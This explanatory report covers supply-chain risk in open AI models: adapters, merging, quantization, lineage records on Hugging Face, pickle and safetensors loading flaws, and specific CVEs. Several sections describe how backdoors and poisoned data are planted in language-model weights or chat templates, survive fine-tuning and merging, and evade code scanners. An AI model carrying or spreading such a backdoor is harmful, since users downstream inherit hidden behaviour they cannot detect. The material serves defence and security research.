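# Supply chain risk in open models: base models, adapters, datasets and merges

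## How open models are shared, changed and shared again

An open model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machine, change it, and publish the new version for others to change again. Most of this exchange happens on hubs, public sites where people publish and download models and datasets. The largest hub belongs to the company Hugging Face, which says the hub holds over two million models. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) notes that a large share of the models there are reworked versions of a few popular ones.

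Supply chain risk is the risk that something harmful added at one point in the exchange reaches people further along who have never heard of whoever added it. How far it can spread depends on what people download and how they make new models from existing ones. A model's lineage is the chain of models and datasets it was made from.

### What a repository contains

Every model on a hub has a repository, a folder that holds its weights, settings and documentation. The weights take up nearly all the space. Hugging Face's file list for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, shows a weights file of 548 megabytes and a configuration file of 665 bytes. The configuration file records the shape of the network, such as how many layers it has and how wide they are. Without it, software can't tell where the weights belong in the network. The list also includes the weights in four other file formats,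 for people who use other software. A repository also needs a tokenizer, which converts text into numbers, as Hugging Face's *Quickstart* explains. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one its number.

Chat models also need a chat template, because a language model can only continue a single sequence of tokens. The template is a short script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, with special markers where each speaker begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which derive from the same base model but use different markers, and warns that the wrong markers make such models drastically worse. The template therefore has to be distributed with the model. Sometimes it is a separate file, but in GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file, it is stored with the weights. Fogel,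 Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that users generally treat the template as mere formatting, although it is a program with conditions and loops.

The model card is a text file that documents the repository and describes what the model does well and badly, according to its publisher. Hugging Face's *Sharing* explains that repositories track revisions with Git, the version-control system that programmers use for code, and that a user can request a particular version by commit hash, tag or branch. A repository's name leads to its current files, which can change. GPT-2's repository, for example, has gained and changed files over about six years. A commit hash is a string of characters that identifies one exact state of the repository, so it always leads to the same files.

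### Five ways to make one model from another

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. The starting model is called the base model. Some documentation uses that term only for a model fresh from its first, general training, but a fine-tuned model can also be the base for another fine-tune. Full fine-tuning may change every weight and produces a model as large as the original, so making many variants gets expensive.

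Adapters avoid the expense of retraining a whole model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a base model when the two are loaded together. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the base model and trained only a correction to it, hypothesizing that the change a new task requires is much simpler than the model itself. For example, a weight matrix in OpenAI's GPT-3 with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns holds about 151 million numbers. LoRA can build the correction by multiplying a 12,288-by-2 matrix by a 2-by-12,288 matrix, which together hold 49,152 numbers. When the model runs, the software passes the same input through the frozen matrix and the correction, then adds the results. Using slightly larger correction matrices on only some parts of GPT-3's layers reduced the file stored for each new task from 350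 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

An adapter's repository is small. The example in Hugging Face's *Quicktour* has two files, a configuration and 6.3 megabytes of weights, for a base model of about 700 megabytes. The adapter does not work without the base model, so its user depends on two repositories, often with different owners.

A developer can also add the adapter's corrections directly to the base model's weights. If B is a weight in the base and Δ is the adapter's correction to it, the developer computes W = B + Δ once for every weight and saves the result as an ordinary full-size model. Hugging Face's documentation recommends this as a way to remove the small delay that a separate adapter adds. However, the new weights don't show how much of each value came from the base and how much from the adapter.

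Merging combines the weights of two or more models without any further training. The standard formula builds on the same idea of a base plus a difference:

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B)

B is again a weight in the base, W₁ and W₂ are the same weight in two fine-tunes of that base, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each change goes into the merge. Suppose B is 1.00, the first fine-tune raised it to 1.20, the second lowered it to 0.90, and both λs are 0.5. The differences from the base are 0.20 and −0.10. Halving them gives 0.10 and −0.05, so the merged weight is 1.00 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 1.05. Merging software repeats this for every weight in the model. The formula comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which calls the difference between a fine-tune and its base a task vector. A task vector contains every change made by fine-tuning, wanted or unwanted, and the formula scales all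 of those changes by the same factor.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that merging works mainly because the parent models share a base. Two networks trained separately from scratch may store the same skill in different places, since the order of units inside a layer is arbitrary, so averaging their weights can mix unrelated things. Fine-tunes of one base keep its order of units, and their weights stay close to the base's and therefore to each other's. Under standard assumptions, the error of a plain average of two models exceeds the parents' average error by at most an amount proportional to the squared distance between their weights.

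Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, collected twelve public fine-tunes of each of four base models and merged them in random groups with six methods. Only the simple formula above gave reliable gains across sixteen benchmarks, and the average gain was generally under 1%. The choice of method also affects what a merge inherits. TIES-Merging, one of the more elaborate methods, discards small changes and those that point against the majority, so in the worked example it could drop one fine-tune's change entirely.

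Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, so that the model runs on smaller machines. According to Hugging Face's *Quantization concepts*, a copy with 8-bit weights is roughly a quarter of the size of one with 32-bit weights. Quantization also rounds the weights. If the coarser scale had steps of 0.04, the merged weight of 1.05 would become 1.04, and nearly every other weight would shift a little too. Model developers typically release the full-precision weights and leave the GGUF copies to volunteers, as Fogel and colleagues describe, so the file a person runs often comes from someone the original developer doesn't know.

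In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists six distilled models, which the company made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples prepared with its own larger models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, got its starting weights from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and much of its new behaviour from DeepSeek's samples. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) presents family trees of Hugging Face's models built from four kinds of link (fine-tune, adapter, quantization and merge). Only a merge has several parents in these trees, and there is no separate kind of link between a teacher and the model trained on its outputs.

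### Three different faults

People use "malicious model" for at least three things, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

A malicious file attacks the computer or the person that loads it. Some weight formats can carry program code, and some repositories include scripts for the loading software to run. The attack works only if the victim loads the file with software that executes the code. Nobody has to prompt the model, and the model may work normally. The code does not pass through training or merging. A developer who fine-tunes the model saves new weights with their own software, so the attacker's code stays in the old file unless the developer copies that file across.

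Hidden instructions can be stored in a file beside the weights or packed with them. The chat template is the natural place for them because its output becomes part of everything the model receives. Fogel and colleagues changed only the templates of eighteen models and made them misbehave on chosen inputs without measurably worsening their performance on ordinary ones. Because the weights are unchanged, the harm occurs only when someone runs the model with the altered template. Hidden instructions spread to derived models when people copy these files, which they do routinely. In Hugging Face's public repository *custom_generate_example*, for instance, the change note beside the chat template is "copy from original repo".

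A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model's weights that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of access that can let an attacker plant one during or after fine-tuning: to the training data, to the weights, to a channel for sharing adapters, or to a commercial fine-tuning service that accepts customers' data. Poisoning is placing harmful examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor can do harm only when someone runs the model and the trigger appears in its input. Because a backdoor needs no program code, a scanner that searches for code will not detect it.

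A backdoor in a model's weights is also the fault most likely to pass to its descendants, because people build on the weights. Fine-tuning starts from them, and an adapter leaves them in place. A merge takes in a fraction of each parent's changes, and quantization rounds all the weights. Distillation normally passes on only what shows in the teacher's outputs. A backdoor that a model inherits from an ancestor is called an inherited backdoor. It may not survive, since most of these operations also alter the weights, but Li and colleagues list survival through further fine-tuning and merging among attackers' goals.

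Some inherited faults arise without an attacker. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training, making it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. This effect needs no trigger, and a later developer can unknowingly build on the weakened model.

### BadNets and the model supply chain

Researchers were worried about inherited backdoors before today's language models existed. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studied them in image classifiers, at a time when developers already saved money by downloading a trained network and adapting it. In the paper's first experiment, with handwritten digits, the backdoored network's error rate on normal images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean network's, so a buyer who tested it on normal images would have accepted it.

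To test whether a retrained model inherits a backdoor, the researchers then trained a classifier of US traffic signs to misread signs with a particular visual mark, and retrained it on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly better than the 72.7% of a control retrained from a network without the backdoor. On signs with the mark, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, against 70.2% for the control.

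So the backdoor survived but was much weaker than in the US network, which had classified only 1.3% of marked signs correctly. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from a version that the researchers had deliberately strengthened, losing some normal accuracy. The set-up also made survival more likely, because the retraining replaced only the last three layers and kept the earlier ones, which included units that responded only to the mark. A developer who fine-tunes every weight of a language model changes far more of the model.

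Gu and colleagues also looked at how people got their models. They examined the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection of 39 models, and called the process of finding, downloading and retraining them the model supply chain, by analogy with physical goods. Many entries came with a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that lets a user check the download. One model's published hash did not match its file. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. The researchers guessed that the owner had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. That is probably right, but a malicious substitution would have looked the same. Another 22 entries had no hash.

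Gu and colleagues recommended borrowing practices from software security, such as getting models from trusted sources over secure channels and having repositories require digital signatures. These measures help establish who published a file and whether it changed on the way, but they help less once a bad component is in use. When a software library contains malicious code, an engineer can usually read the source, find the offending lines and swap in a clean release. The programs that use the library keep working because it remained a separate part. Weights have no source lines to read, and Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to be hard to detect because nobody can easily explain what a trained network does.

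Users cannot simply remove a parent model from a model derived from it. The merged weight of 1.05 does not show that one fine-tune added 0.10 and the other subtracted 0.05. If the second fine-tune proves to have a backdoor, the publisher can redo the merge without it, provided they know which models went in. If the base has the backdoor, everyone who fine-tuned it has to find a clean base and train again. A bad adapter is easier to remove. While it is still separate, the user can delete it. Hu and colleagues note that even an adapter folded into the model can be subtracted, but this works only for someone who still has the adapter.

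## What the public record of model descent shows and leaves out

Redoing a merge without its bad parent requires a record of the parents. Some publishers on Hugging Face provide one, and researchers have used these records to draw very large family trees. But most models on the hub have no listed parent, and records of training data are even sparser.

### Lineage as a graph

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, describe lineage as a directed acyclic graph. Each point in the graph is a model, and each arrow runs from a model to another one made from it. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, since a model can't be its own ancestor.

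That is true of exact versions of a model, but not always of repositories. Suppose an owner publishes a model, a stranger fine-tunes it, and the owner then replaces the original files with a model built on the stranger's version. Each repository is now an ancestor of the other. Horwitz and colleagues avoid this problem by having each point represent a model at one moment in its training.

Their graph records training data as a note on an arrow. Poisoned data is easier to trace if datasets are separate points in the graph. A fine-tune then has two incoming arrows, one from its base model and one from its data. A merge is the only kind of model with more than one parent model. In distillation, one arrow runs from the teacher to the dataset of its outputs, and another runs from that dataset to the student.

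A root is a model with no parent, and a leaf is one with no children. Horwitz and colleagues point out that a model implicitly inherits the training data of all its ancestors. Someone who fine-tunes an already fine-tuned model may have checked their own examples carefully but never seen the data used to train the base model or the first fine-tune.

### The base_model field

Hugging Face's record of model descent depends on one field in a repository's metadata, base_model. The publisher or their training software enters the parent model's name there. The hub turns the entry into a tag that also gives the type of relationship, such as fine-tune or adapter. The field is optional, and nobody verifies the entry.

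Entries on Hugging Face vary a good deal in how clearly they identify a base model. In a list of new models from August 2026, one adapter's base_model tag names Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a public model. Another adapter's tag names a folder under "/cache/models" on the uploader's own machine, which training software probably filled in automatically. An adapter from May 2026 has no base_model tag, and its model card is an unfilled template with "More Information Needed" where the developer's name should be.

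Anyone who tries to run an adapter like that will at least notice that its base is missing. A full fine-tune runs even when the base-model field is blank, so nobody has much reason to complain.

Even a correct entry gives the parent's name without a commit hash, so it doesn't show which version the publisher used. Nobody checks the field, so a publisher can name a well-regarded parent that the model never had, or leave out an embarrassing one.

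### What the family trees look like

Laufer and colleagues built their trees from these tags. They downloaded the metadata of 1.86 million models through the hub's API, fetched the model cards separately, and linked each model to any parent named in its tags.

One example is the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, which has 147 members over five generations. IBM's base model has 18 children, of which five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantized copies. The remaining 128 models all descend from two of the fine-tunes, so a fault introduced in either could reach many models whose publishers see themselves as building on IBM's work.

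Laufer and colleagues found that adapters and quantized copies are far less likely than fine-tunes to have descendants. They also found chains nearly 40 generations deep, but many families are broad and shallow, with low structural virality (the average number of steps between two members of a family). Inherited faults can spread more easily in a shallow family, because a backdoor in the root has to survive only one or two derivations to reach most of the descendants. Over a 40-generation chain, it would have many chances to disappear.

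Merges are much rarer than the other kinds of link, but they connect families that would otherwise be separate. Horwitz and colleagues mapped about 63,000 models in 28 separate groups, with more than 65,000 links between models. If every model had at most one parent, there would be 28 fewer links than models, so at least 2,000 or so links must lead to second or further parents. Merging is about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models, and merged language models are often more popular than their parents. Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging keeps spreading, nearly all models on the hub could become part of a single connected family.

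Derived models tend to have less documentation than their parents. On average, a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derived models have cards that include the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

Licences also change between parent and child models. Of 320,065 parent–child pairs that Laufer and colleagues examined, 14.98% had different licences, usually because restrictive terms had been replaced with permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement. When a child of a Gemma-licensed model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains that requirement. Some of these changes may break the parent's terms. Since licences change even though publishers have a legal reason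 to copy them faithfully, warnings about training data are unlikely to be preserved more reliably.

The trees also omit relationships that nobody records as descent. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B are two sizes of the same release, but each counts as the root of its own family. Models like these may well share training data, so one poisoned dataset could affect both families even though the trees show no link between them.

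### How many models name no parent

Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face had a parent listed, at a time when the hub held over 1.5 million models. The other 70% or more include an unknown number that were trained from scratch and have no parent to list, so the share with a parent missing from the record is smaller.

In the paper by Horwitz and colleagues, "over 60%" is the share of models with no documentation, but the figure also circulates as the share that name no parent. The two shares differ because a model can have a long card that never mentions its base. The figure is shaky even as a measure of documentation. The same paper elsewhere puts the share without a model card at over 50%, while Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67.04% of models, which leaves only a third without. Part of the gap may come from what counts as a card, since the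 shortest one in the Laufer data has 11 characters. For tracing descent, the figure to use is the one below 30%.

Laufer and colleagues add that model cards are missing far more often among models with no recorded relatives. So when a model's parent isn't named, there is often no card to search for clues either. Researchers can sometimes identify a missing parent by comparing weights, but the hub doesn't rely on this when it draws a family tree.

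The hub is also growing faster than anyone could document it by hand. According to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025), the first million models took over 1,000 days from the start of tracking in March 2022, and the second million took 335. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) that there were more than three million by the end of November 2026. In September, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds. Agents could improve the record if they fill in the base_model field every time, but they could also add many more entries that point to local folders.

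### Datasets and teachers

Repositories can list their training datasets in a similar way, but the entries are often useless for tracing. Laufer and colleagues found that the most common dataset name was "imagefolder", the generic label Hugging Face's software gives to any folder of images. Thousands of models can therefore have the same entry and no data in common.

Large developers disclose less than they used to. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of downloads going to models with available, disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Because this is a share of downloads, the fall reflects the models people use rather than the many obscure repositories. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the account of its training data that the Open Source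 Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, asks for. Among the exceptions outside that group, Mozilla mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that released a national model together with its data and training code.

Teacher models are even harder to trace, since none of the hub's four kinds of link records them. Often the only clue is a name. A June 2026 listing on Hugging Face includes a repository called Qwen3.5-9B-DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GGUF. The name suggests a Qwen model trained on outputs from a DeepSeek model and then converted to GGUF. A family tree built from base_model tags would at best show only the link to Qwen.

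### A few roots and very many leaves

In an August 2026 report on the state of open models, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models. Google's models had 82,506. During the first seven months of the year, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day.

Counts of a model's derivatives depend heavily on the counting rule. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or over 200,000 when it included every model that tags Qwen. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, told Fortune (2026) in August that the total was above 300,000. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* leaves out derivatives with five downloads or fewer, to keep only meaningful ones. None of these counts measures how many models would inherit a fault in Qwen, because a fault in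 one release would reach only that release's descendants, and a count that relies on tags misses every descendant whose publisher left the tag blank.

Still, a small number of models supports most of the others. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, follow about 1,500 mainline open models, which they describe as the foundation of the whole ecosystem. Downloads are even more concentrated than descent. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, says that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. With 2.96 million model repositories on the hub, that is about 44,000 of them. At the other end, 85.6% have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. (The spring report put that share at about half, so the two reports probably don't count in the same way.)

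To see what this means for risk, take a fault in some model v. A rough count of the downloads it affects is

E(v) = d(v) + Σ s(v,u) · d(u)

Here d is a model's download count, the sum runs over every descendant u of v, and s(v,u) is the chance that the fault is still present in u. Suppose a base model has 10,000 downloads and 1,000 descendants with 200 downloads each, and half of the descendants inherit the fault. The base contributes 10,000 and the descendants contribute 0.5 × 200,000 = 100,000. Most of the harm is then in repositories that the base model's publisher doesn't control. A leaf has no descendants, so the second term is zero and a fault in a typical leaf affects fewer than 200 downloads.

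Download counts, however, are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Automated systems fetch small models repeatedly, while a company may serve a million customers from one download. Popular models also stay popular for years. According to The AI Wire, thirteen of the 25 most downloaded repositories date from 2022 and none from 2026, so a fault in an old model can keep reaching new users long after its developers have moved on to other work.

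Some leaves are downloaded very often, and many of these belong to repackagers, accounts that convert other people's models into formats that are easier to run or train. Hugging Face's August report ranks one repackager, Unsloth, as the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, behind Qwen and Google. Unsloth publishes quantized copies and copies prepared for fine-tuning, many of them made from Qwen models. Two of its quantized Qwen copies had over 700,000 downloads each in the June listing. When a developer fine-tunes one of Unsloth's Qwen copies and names it in the base_model field, that copy becomes the parent and the original Qwen model becomes the grandparent.

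The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen published 54, or about 0.2%. Most repackagers provide a useful service, and these numbers are not evidence that Unsloth's files are unsafe. But a repackager could introduce a fault by accident or on purpose, and inspecting Alibaba's original files would not reveal it.

### An example chain

An invented line of models makes the problem concrete.

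| Item | What it is | What a complete record would name |
|---|---|---|
| D | A public dataset that someone has poisoned | The sources of its examples |
| B | A base model from a large developer, with no fault | Its training data |
| F | B fine-tuned on D | B and D |
| G | B with an adapter folded into its weights | B and the adapter |
| M | A merge of F and G | F and G |
| Q | A quantized copy of M, published by another account | M |
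| The application | A product that runs Q | Q |

Neither the person who fine-tuned F nor anyone after them knew that D was poisoned. How would the application's owner find out?

The owner could start from Q and work backwards. If the account that made Q filled in the base_model field, the owner finds M. If M's publisher listed both parents, the owner finds F and G. If F's publisher named the dataset as well as the base, the owner finds D. Tracing Q back to D requires all three entries. If each publisher fills in the necessary entry four times out of five, independently of the others, the chance that all three are present is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If each does so half the time, the chance is 12.5%. The real rates are unknown, but the dataset entry is probably the one most often missing.

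The record can also look complete when a model is missing from it. If M's publisher lists only G, the owner can trace Q through M and G to B, a respectable base model, and has no reason to suspect that F exists.

An owner who does trace their model back to D learns the dataset's name, but that name leads only to the current version. D's publisher may have removed the harmful examples after F was trained. The dataset would then look clean, even though F was trained on the poisoned version.

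A warning that came to the owner would be more useful. Suppose D's publisher discovers the poisoning and posts a notice on the dataset's page. The publisher of F might see it, or might have stopped maintaining F two years ago. Someone would then have to find every model that lists F as a parent, and every copy of those models. Software can help by collecting the base_model entries and tracing them from parent to child, but it finds only the descendants whose publishers declared the parent, and no one along the chain has the job of running the search. The search may also miss the application's owner, since a product that runs Q needn't have a repository on the hub.

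Ordinary use of the application wouldn't reveal a backdoor from D either, because it would stay hidden until its trigger appeared. An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system, could include D, but only if whoever wrote the list knew that F was trained on it. Even an owner who learned all this would not know whether Q has the backdoor, because it may not have survived the merge and the quantization.

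## What can run when a model is loaded, and what safetensors prevents

Even if the application's owner has traced Q's ancestors, loading the model can run a stranger's code on their machine. The risk depends on the format of the weights file and on what else the software reads with it. For years most weights came as pickle files, which can run code by design. Hugging Face introduced safetensors in 2022 to replace them.

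### Pickle files contain instructions

Pickle is Python's standard way of saving an object to a file and rebuilding it later. PyTorch, a library that many developers use to train and run models, uses it by default. Programmers can define their own types of object, so no fixed list of types could cover them all, and pickle instead stores instructions for rebuilding the object. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of the software that reads these files, calls the result a pickle program, meaning a sequence of simple commands that the loader carries out in order.

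One pickle command makes the loader look up a function by name, and another makes it call that function with values from the file. In an ordinary weights file, the function does something routine, such as arranging numbers into a table. But by default the loader accepts any function it can find on the machine, including functions that delete files or start other programs. Pickle stores only the function's name, so the attacker doesn't have to put the harmful code in the file. The call happens during loading, before anyone prompts the model, and the same file can still provide working weights.

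The documentation for Python's *pickle* module warns that the module "is not secure" and advises people to load only data they trust. It suggests JSON, a plain text format, for untrusted data. By default, JSON can represent only basic types such as text, numbers and lists. This is inconvenient for programmers, but a program reading JSON never has to call a function named in the file.

Storing weights requires very little of pickle's flexibility. A PyTorch file is normally a ZIP archive that keeps the numbers in separate files and uses pickle only to describe how to assemble them into tensors (blocks of numbers with a shape, such as weight matrices). The danger therefore comes from the small pickle part, since the gigabytes of numbers are only data.

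### PyTorch's restricted mode

Assembling tensors takes only a few functions, so PyTorch can refuse all the others. Its restricted mode, a setting named `weights_only`, replaces Python's loader with one that can import only the functions and classes needed for plain tensors and some basic types. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, this mode has been the default since version 2.6. PyTorch had warned of the change since version 2.4. *BC-Breaking Change*, the announcement by the maintainer mikaylagawarecki, illustrates the danger with the example of a ByteDance intern who attacked training on a large cluster, partly by inserting code into saved models.

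The new default stopped some older files from loading. A file that contains a whole model object, rather than only its weights, now produces an error message with instructions to turn the restricted mode off or add the missing functions to the permitted list, but only if the user trusts the source. Someone who just wants the model to load may well turn the mode off, which brings back the original risk.

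The restricted mode still processes an attacker's commands, and it has had security flaws. Corgea's *PyTorch* describes one from 2025, CVE-2025-32434, that let a file run code even with the restricted mode on. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.) Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24747* describes another, in versions before 2.10.0, that let a crafted file corrupt memory and potentially run code. PyTorch's documentation states that the mode doesn't protect against files that crash or stall the loader, and that memory corruption might still be possible. The restricted mode is a large improvement, but users need a recent version of PyTorch to get the fixes for these flaws.

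### How a safetensors file works

A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of the header, N. The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and two offsets for where its data begins and ends. Everything after the header is raw numbers.

Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the format's documentation, gives the example of a tensor of 16-bit numbers with the shape 1 × 16 × 256. Its 4,096 numbers take up two bytes each, or 8,192 bytes in total, so if this tensor comes first, its offsets are 0 and 8,192. If a second tensor has sixteen 32-bit numbers, which take up 64 bytes, its offsets are 8,192 and 8,256. The file must then be 8 + N + 8,256 bytes long, where N is the header's length in bytes.

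The reader can check all this before it uses a single weight. For n tensors in order of position, where tensor i begins at bᵢ and ends at eᵢ in a file of L bytes, four conditions must hold:

- b₁ = 0
- bᵢ₊₁ = eᵢ
- eᵢ − bᵢ = (how many numbers tensor i has) × (bytes per number)
- eₙ = L − 8 − N

Each tensor starts where the one before it ended, so there are no overlaps or gaps. The space each tensor takes up has to match its shape and number type. The last tensor ends where the file ends, so every byte after the header belongs to exactly one tensor. According to a copy of the documentation on GitLink, the rule against gaps prevents polyglots, which are files that are valid in two formats at once.

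Loading a safetensors file runs no code because the header has no place for any. The number type comes from a fixed list, the shape and offsets are whole numbers, and the name is a label, so the loader never has to look up or call a function. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) adds that the header has a hard limit of 100 megabytes, so a file can't keep the loader busy with an endless header.

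These guarantees have limits. Every byte in the data section belongs to a tensor, but it can still carry data the model doesn't need. Fogel and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers hid malware in the lowest-order bits of weights and the model still worked normally. Such data does nothing until another program extracts and runs it. The guarantees also hold only if the reader performs the checks, and in early 2023 the official reader skipped one.

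### The 2023 audit

That spring, the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the safetensors library for Hugging Face, Stability AI and the research group EleutherAI. Two consultants spent a week on the review. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high.

The most serious problem was that the reader didn't compare the last offset with the size of the file. In the example above, it would have accepted extra bytes after the two tensors. The auditors used this to make valid safetensors files that were also valid ZIP archives, PDFs or models in another format. Two programs could then load different models from the same file, one clean and one with a backdoor. Hugging Face fixed the reader so that it rejects files with extra bytes after the last tensor.

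Some of the other findings came from the header's use of JSON, whose rules don't settle how to handle a name that is listed twice. The official reader rejected such headers, but another program might have accepted one of the two entries. Hugging Face responded by improving the format's documentation. Trail of Bits had also recommended replacing JSON with a stricter format and starting each file with an identifying mark and a version number. In 2026, safetensors files still have a JSON header and begin with its length.

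Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings. The remaining finding was that the library accepts empty tensors, which it has to do because PyTorch produces them.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports no critical flaw in the library that would let a file run code. The auditors did find that risk in a separate tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors, because the tool had to load the pickle file first, which could run any code in it. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step. Converting a pickle file protects everyone who downloads the new copy, but the person converting it still risks running malicious code.

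### How common safetensors is

Hugging Face describes safetensors as the default format for distributing models on its hub, but *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that only 6.6% of models have adopted it. Hugging Face's own figure in April 2026 was "tens of thousands of models", which would be less than 4% of the 2.7 million models that *PickleFuzzer* reports for that month, though Hugging Face was probably using the phrase loosely.

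Neither figure measures how much people use safetensors, since most repositories on the hub have hardly any downloads. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted version of the format, notes that many leading models now come out in safetensors by default. The format's share of downloads is probably much higher than its share of repositories.

A repository can also contain both safetensors and pickle files, because publishers keep old files so that old software keeps working. GPT-2's repository, for example, has its weights in five formats. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models on Hugging Face, records whether a model's metadata has an entry for safetensors, but a model with that entry may also have a pickle file.

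Pickle is still widely used. *PickleFuzzer* cites an estimate that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, though some of those downloads may have been of a safetensors file in the same repository. *DITTO* (2026), which presents a scanner for pickle files, examined 10,023 new and popular repositories and found 8,859 pickle files for which Hugging Face had a scan result. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of them safe and 21 unsafe, and had marked the remaining 2,998, about a third, with "caution", which leaves the decision to the user.

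### GGUF

Quantized copies usually come as GGUF files. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million of these on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories, and estimate that 89.5% of the quantized models there use the format.

A GGUF file starts with a mark that identifies the format, a version number, and counts of the tensors and metadata entries. Trail of Bits recommended adding the first two to safetensors. The metadata entries come next and hold the shape of the network, the tokenizer's settings and the chat template. The weights come last, and the file records a shape, number type and offset for each tensor. As in safetensors, the description is separate from the weights, and neither part is a pickle program.

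The chat template is harder to inspect inside a GGUF file than in a separate file. The inference engine (the program that runs the model) executes the template each time someone sends a message.

In 2024 a researcher reported that a malicious template could also run any code on the user's machine. The flaw, CVE-2024-34359, was in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, which placed no restrictions on what templates could do. Version 0.2.72 fixed it by running templates in a sandbox that blocks such actions. A sandboxed template still produces the model's input, so it can put any text there.

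### Custom code and configuration files

Some models have a design that the standard libraries don't support, so their publishers include Python code in the repository. Hugging Face's Transformers, the most common library for loading models from its hub, is supposed to run this code only if the user changes the trust_remote_code option from its default of false to true. In 2026 researchers found several flaws that let a publisher's code run even when the option was false.

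The most widespread flaw, CVE-2026-4372, involved the configuration file. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a malicious configuration could make the library run an attacker's code during a routine load, without warning the user, even with the option set to false. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* lists cloud credentials and access keys among the data the flaw could expose. The format of the weights made no difference.

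Pluto Security, the company that found the flaw, gives the affected versions as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, an entry in a public database of flaws, lists every version before 5.3.0, so versions older than Pluto's range may not be safe either. According to an article on longform.social, the fix came out in version 5.3.0 on 3 March 2026 without any public mention of the flaw. Pluto didn't disclose the flaw until June, so for three months users had no particular reason to hurry to update. When the article appeared, the vulnerable versions still made up about a quarter of weekly installations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports Pluto's estimate that those versions had 232 million downloads in the six months before the fix. Automated systems inflate this figure, as they do for model downloads.

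Users who upgraded to 5.3.0 soon needed to upgrade again. NIST's *CVE-2026-5241*, a US government record, describes a second flaw in the part of Transformers that loads LightGlue, a model for matching points between two images. A repository's own configuration could override the user's choice about whether to run custom code. GitLab lists 5.5.0 as the fix and all earlier versions as affected.

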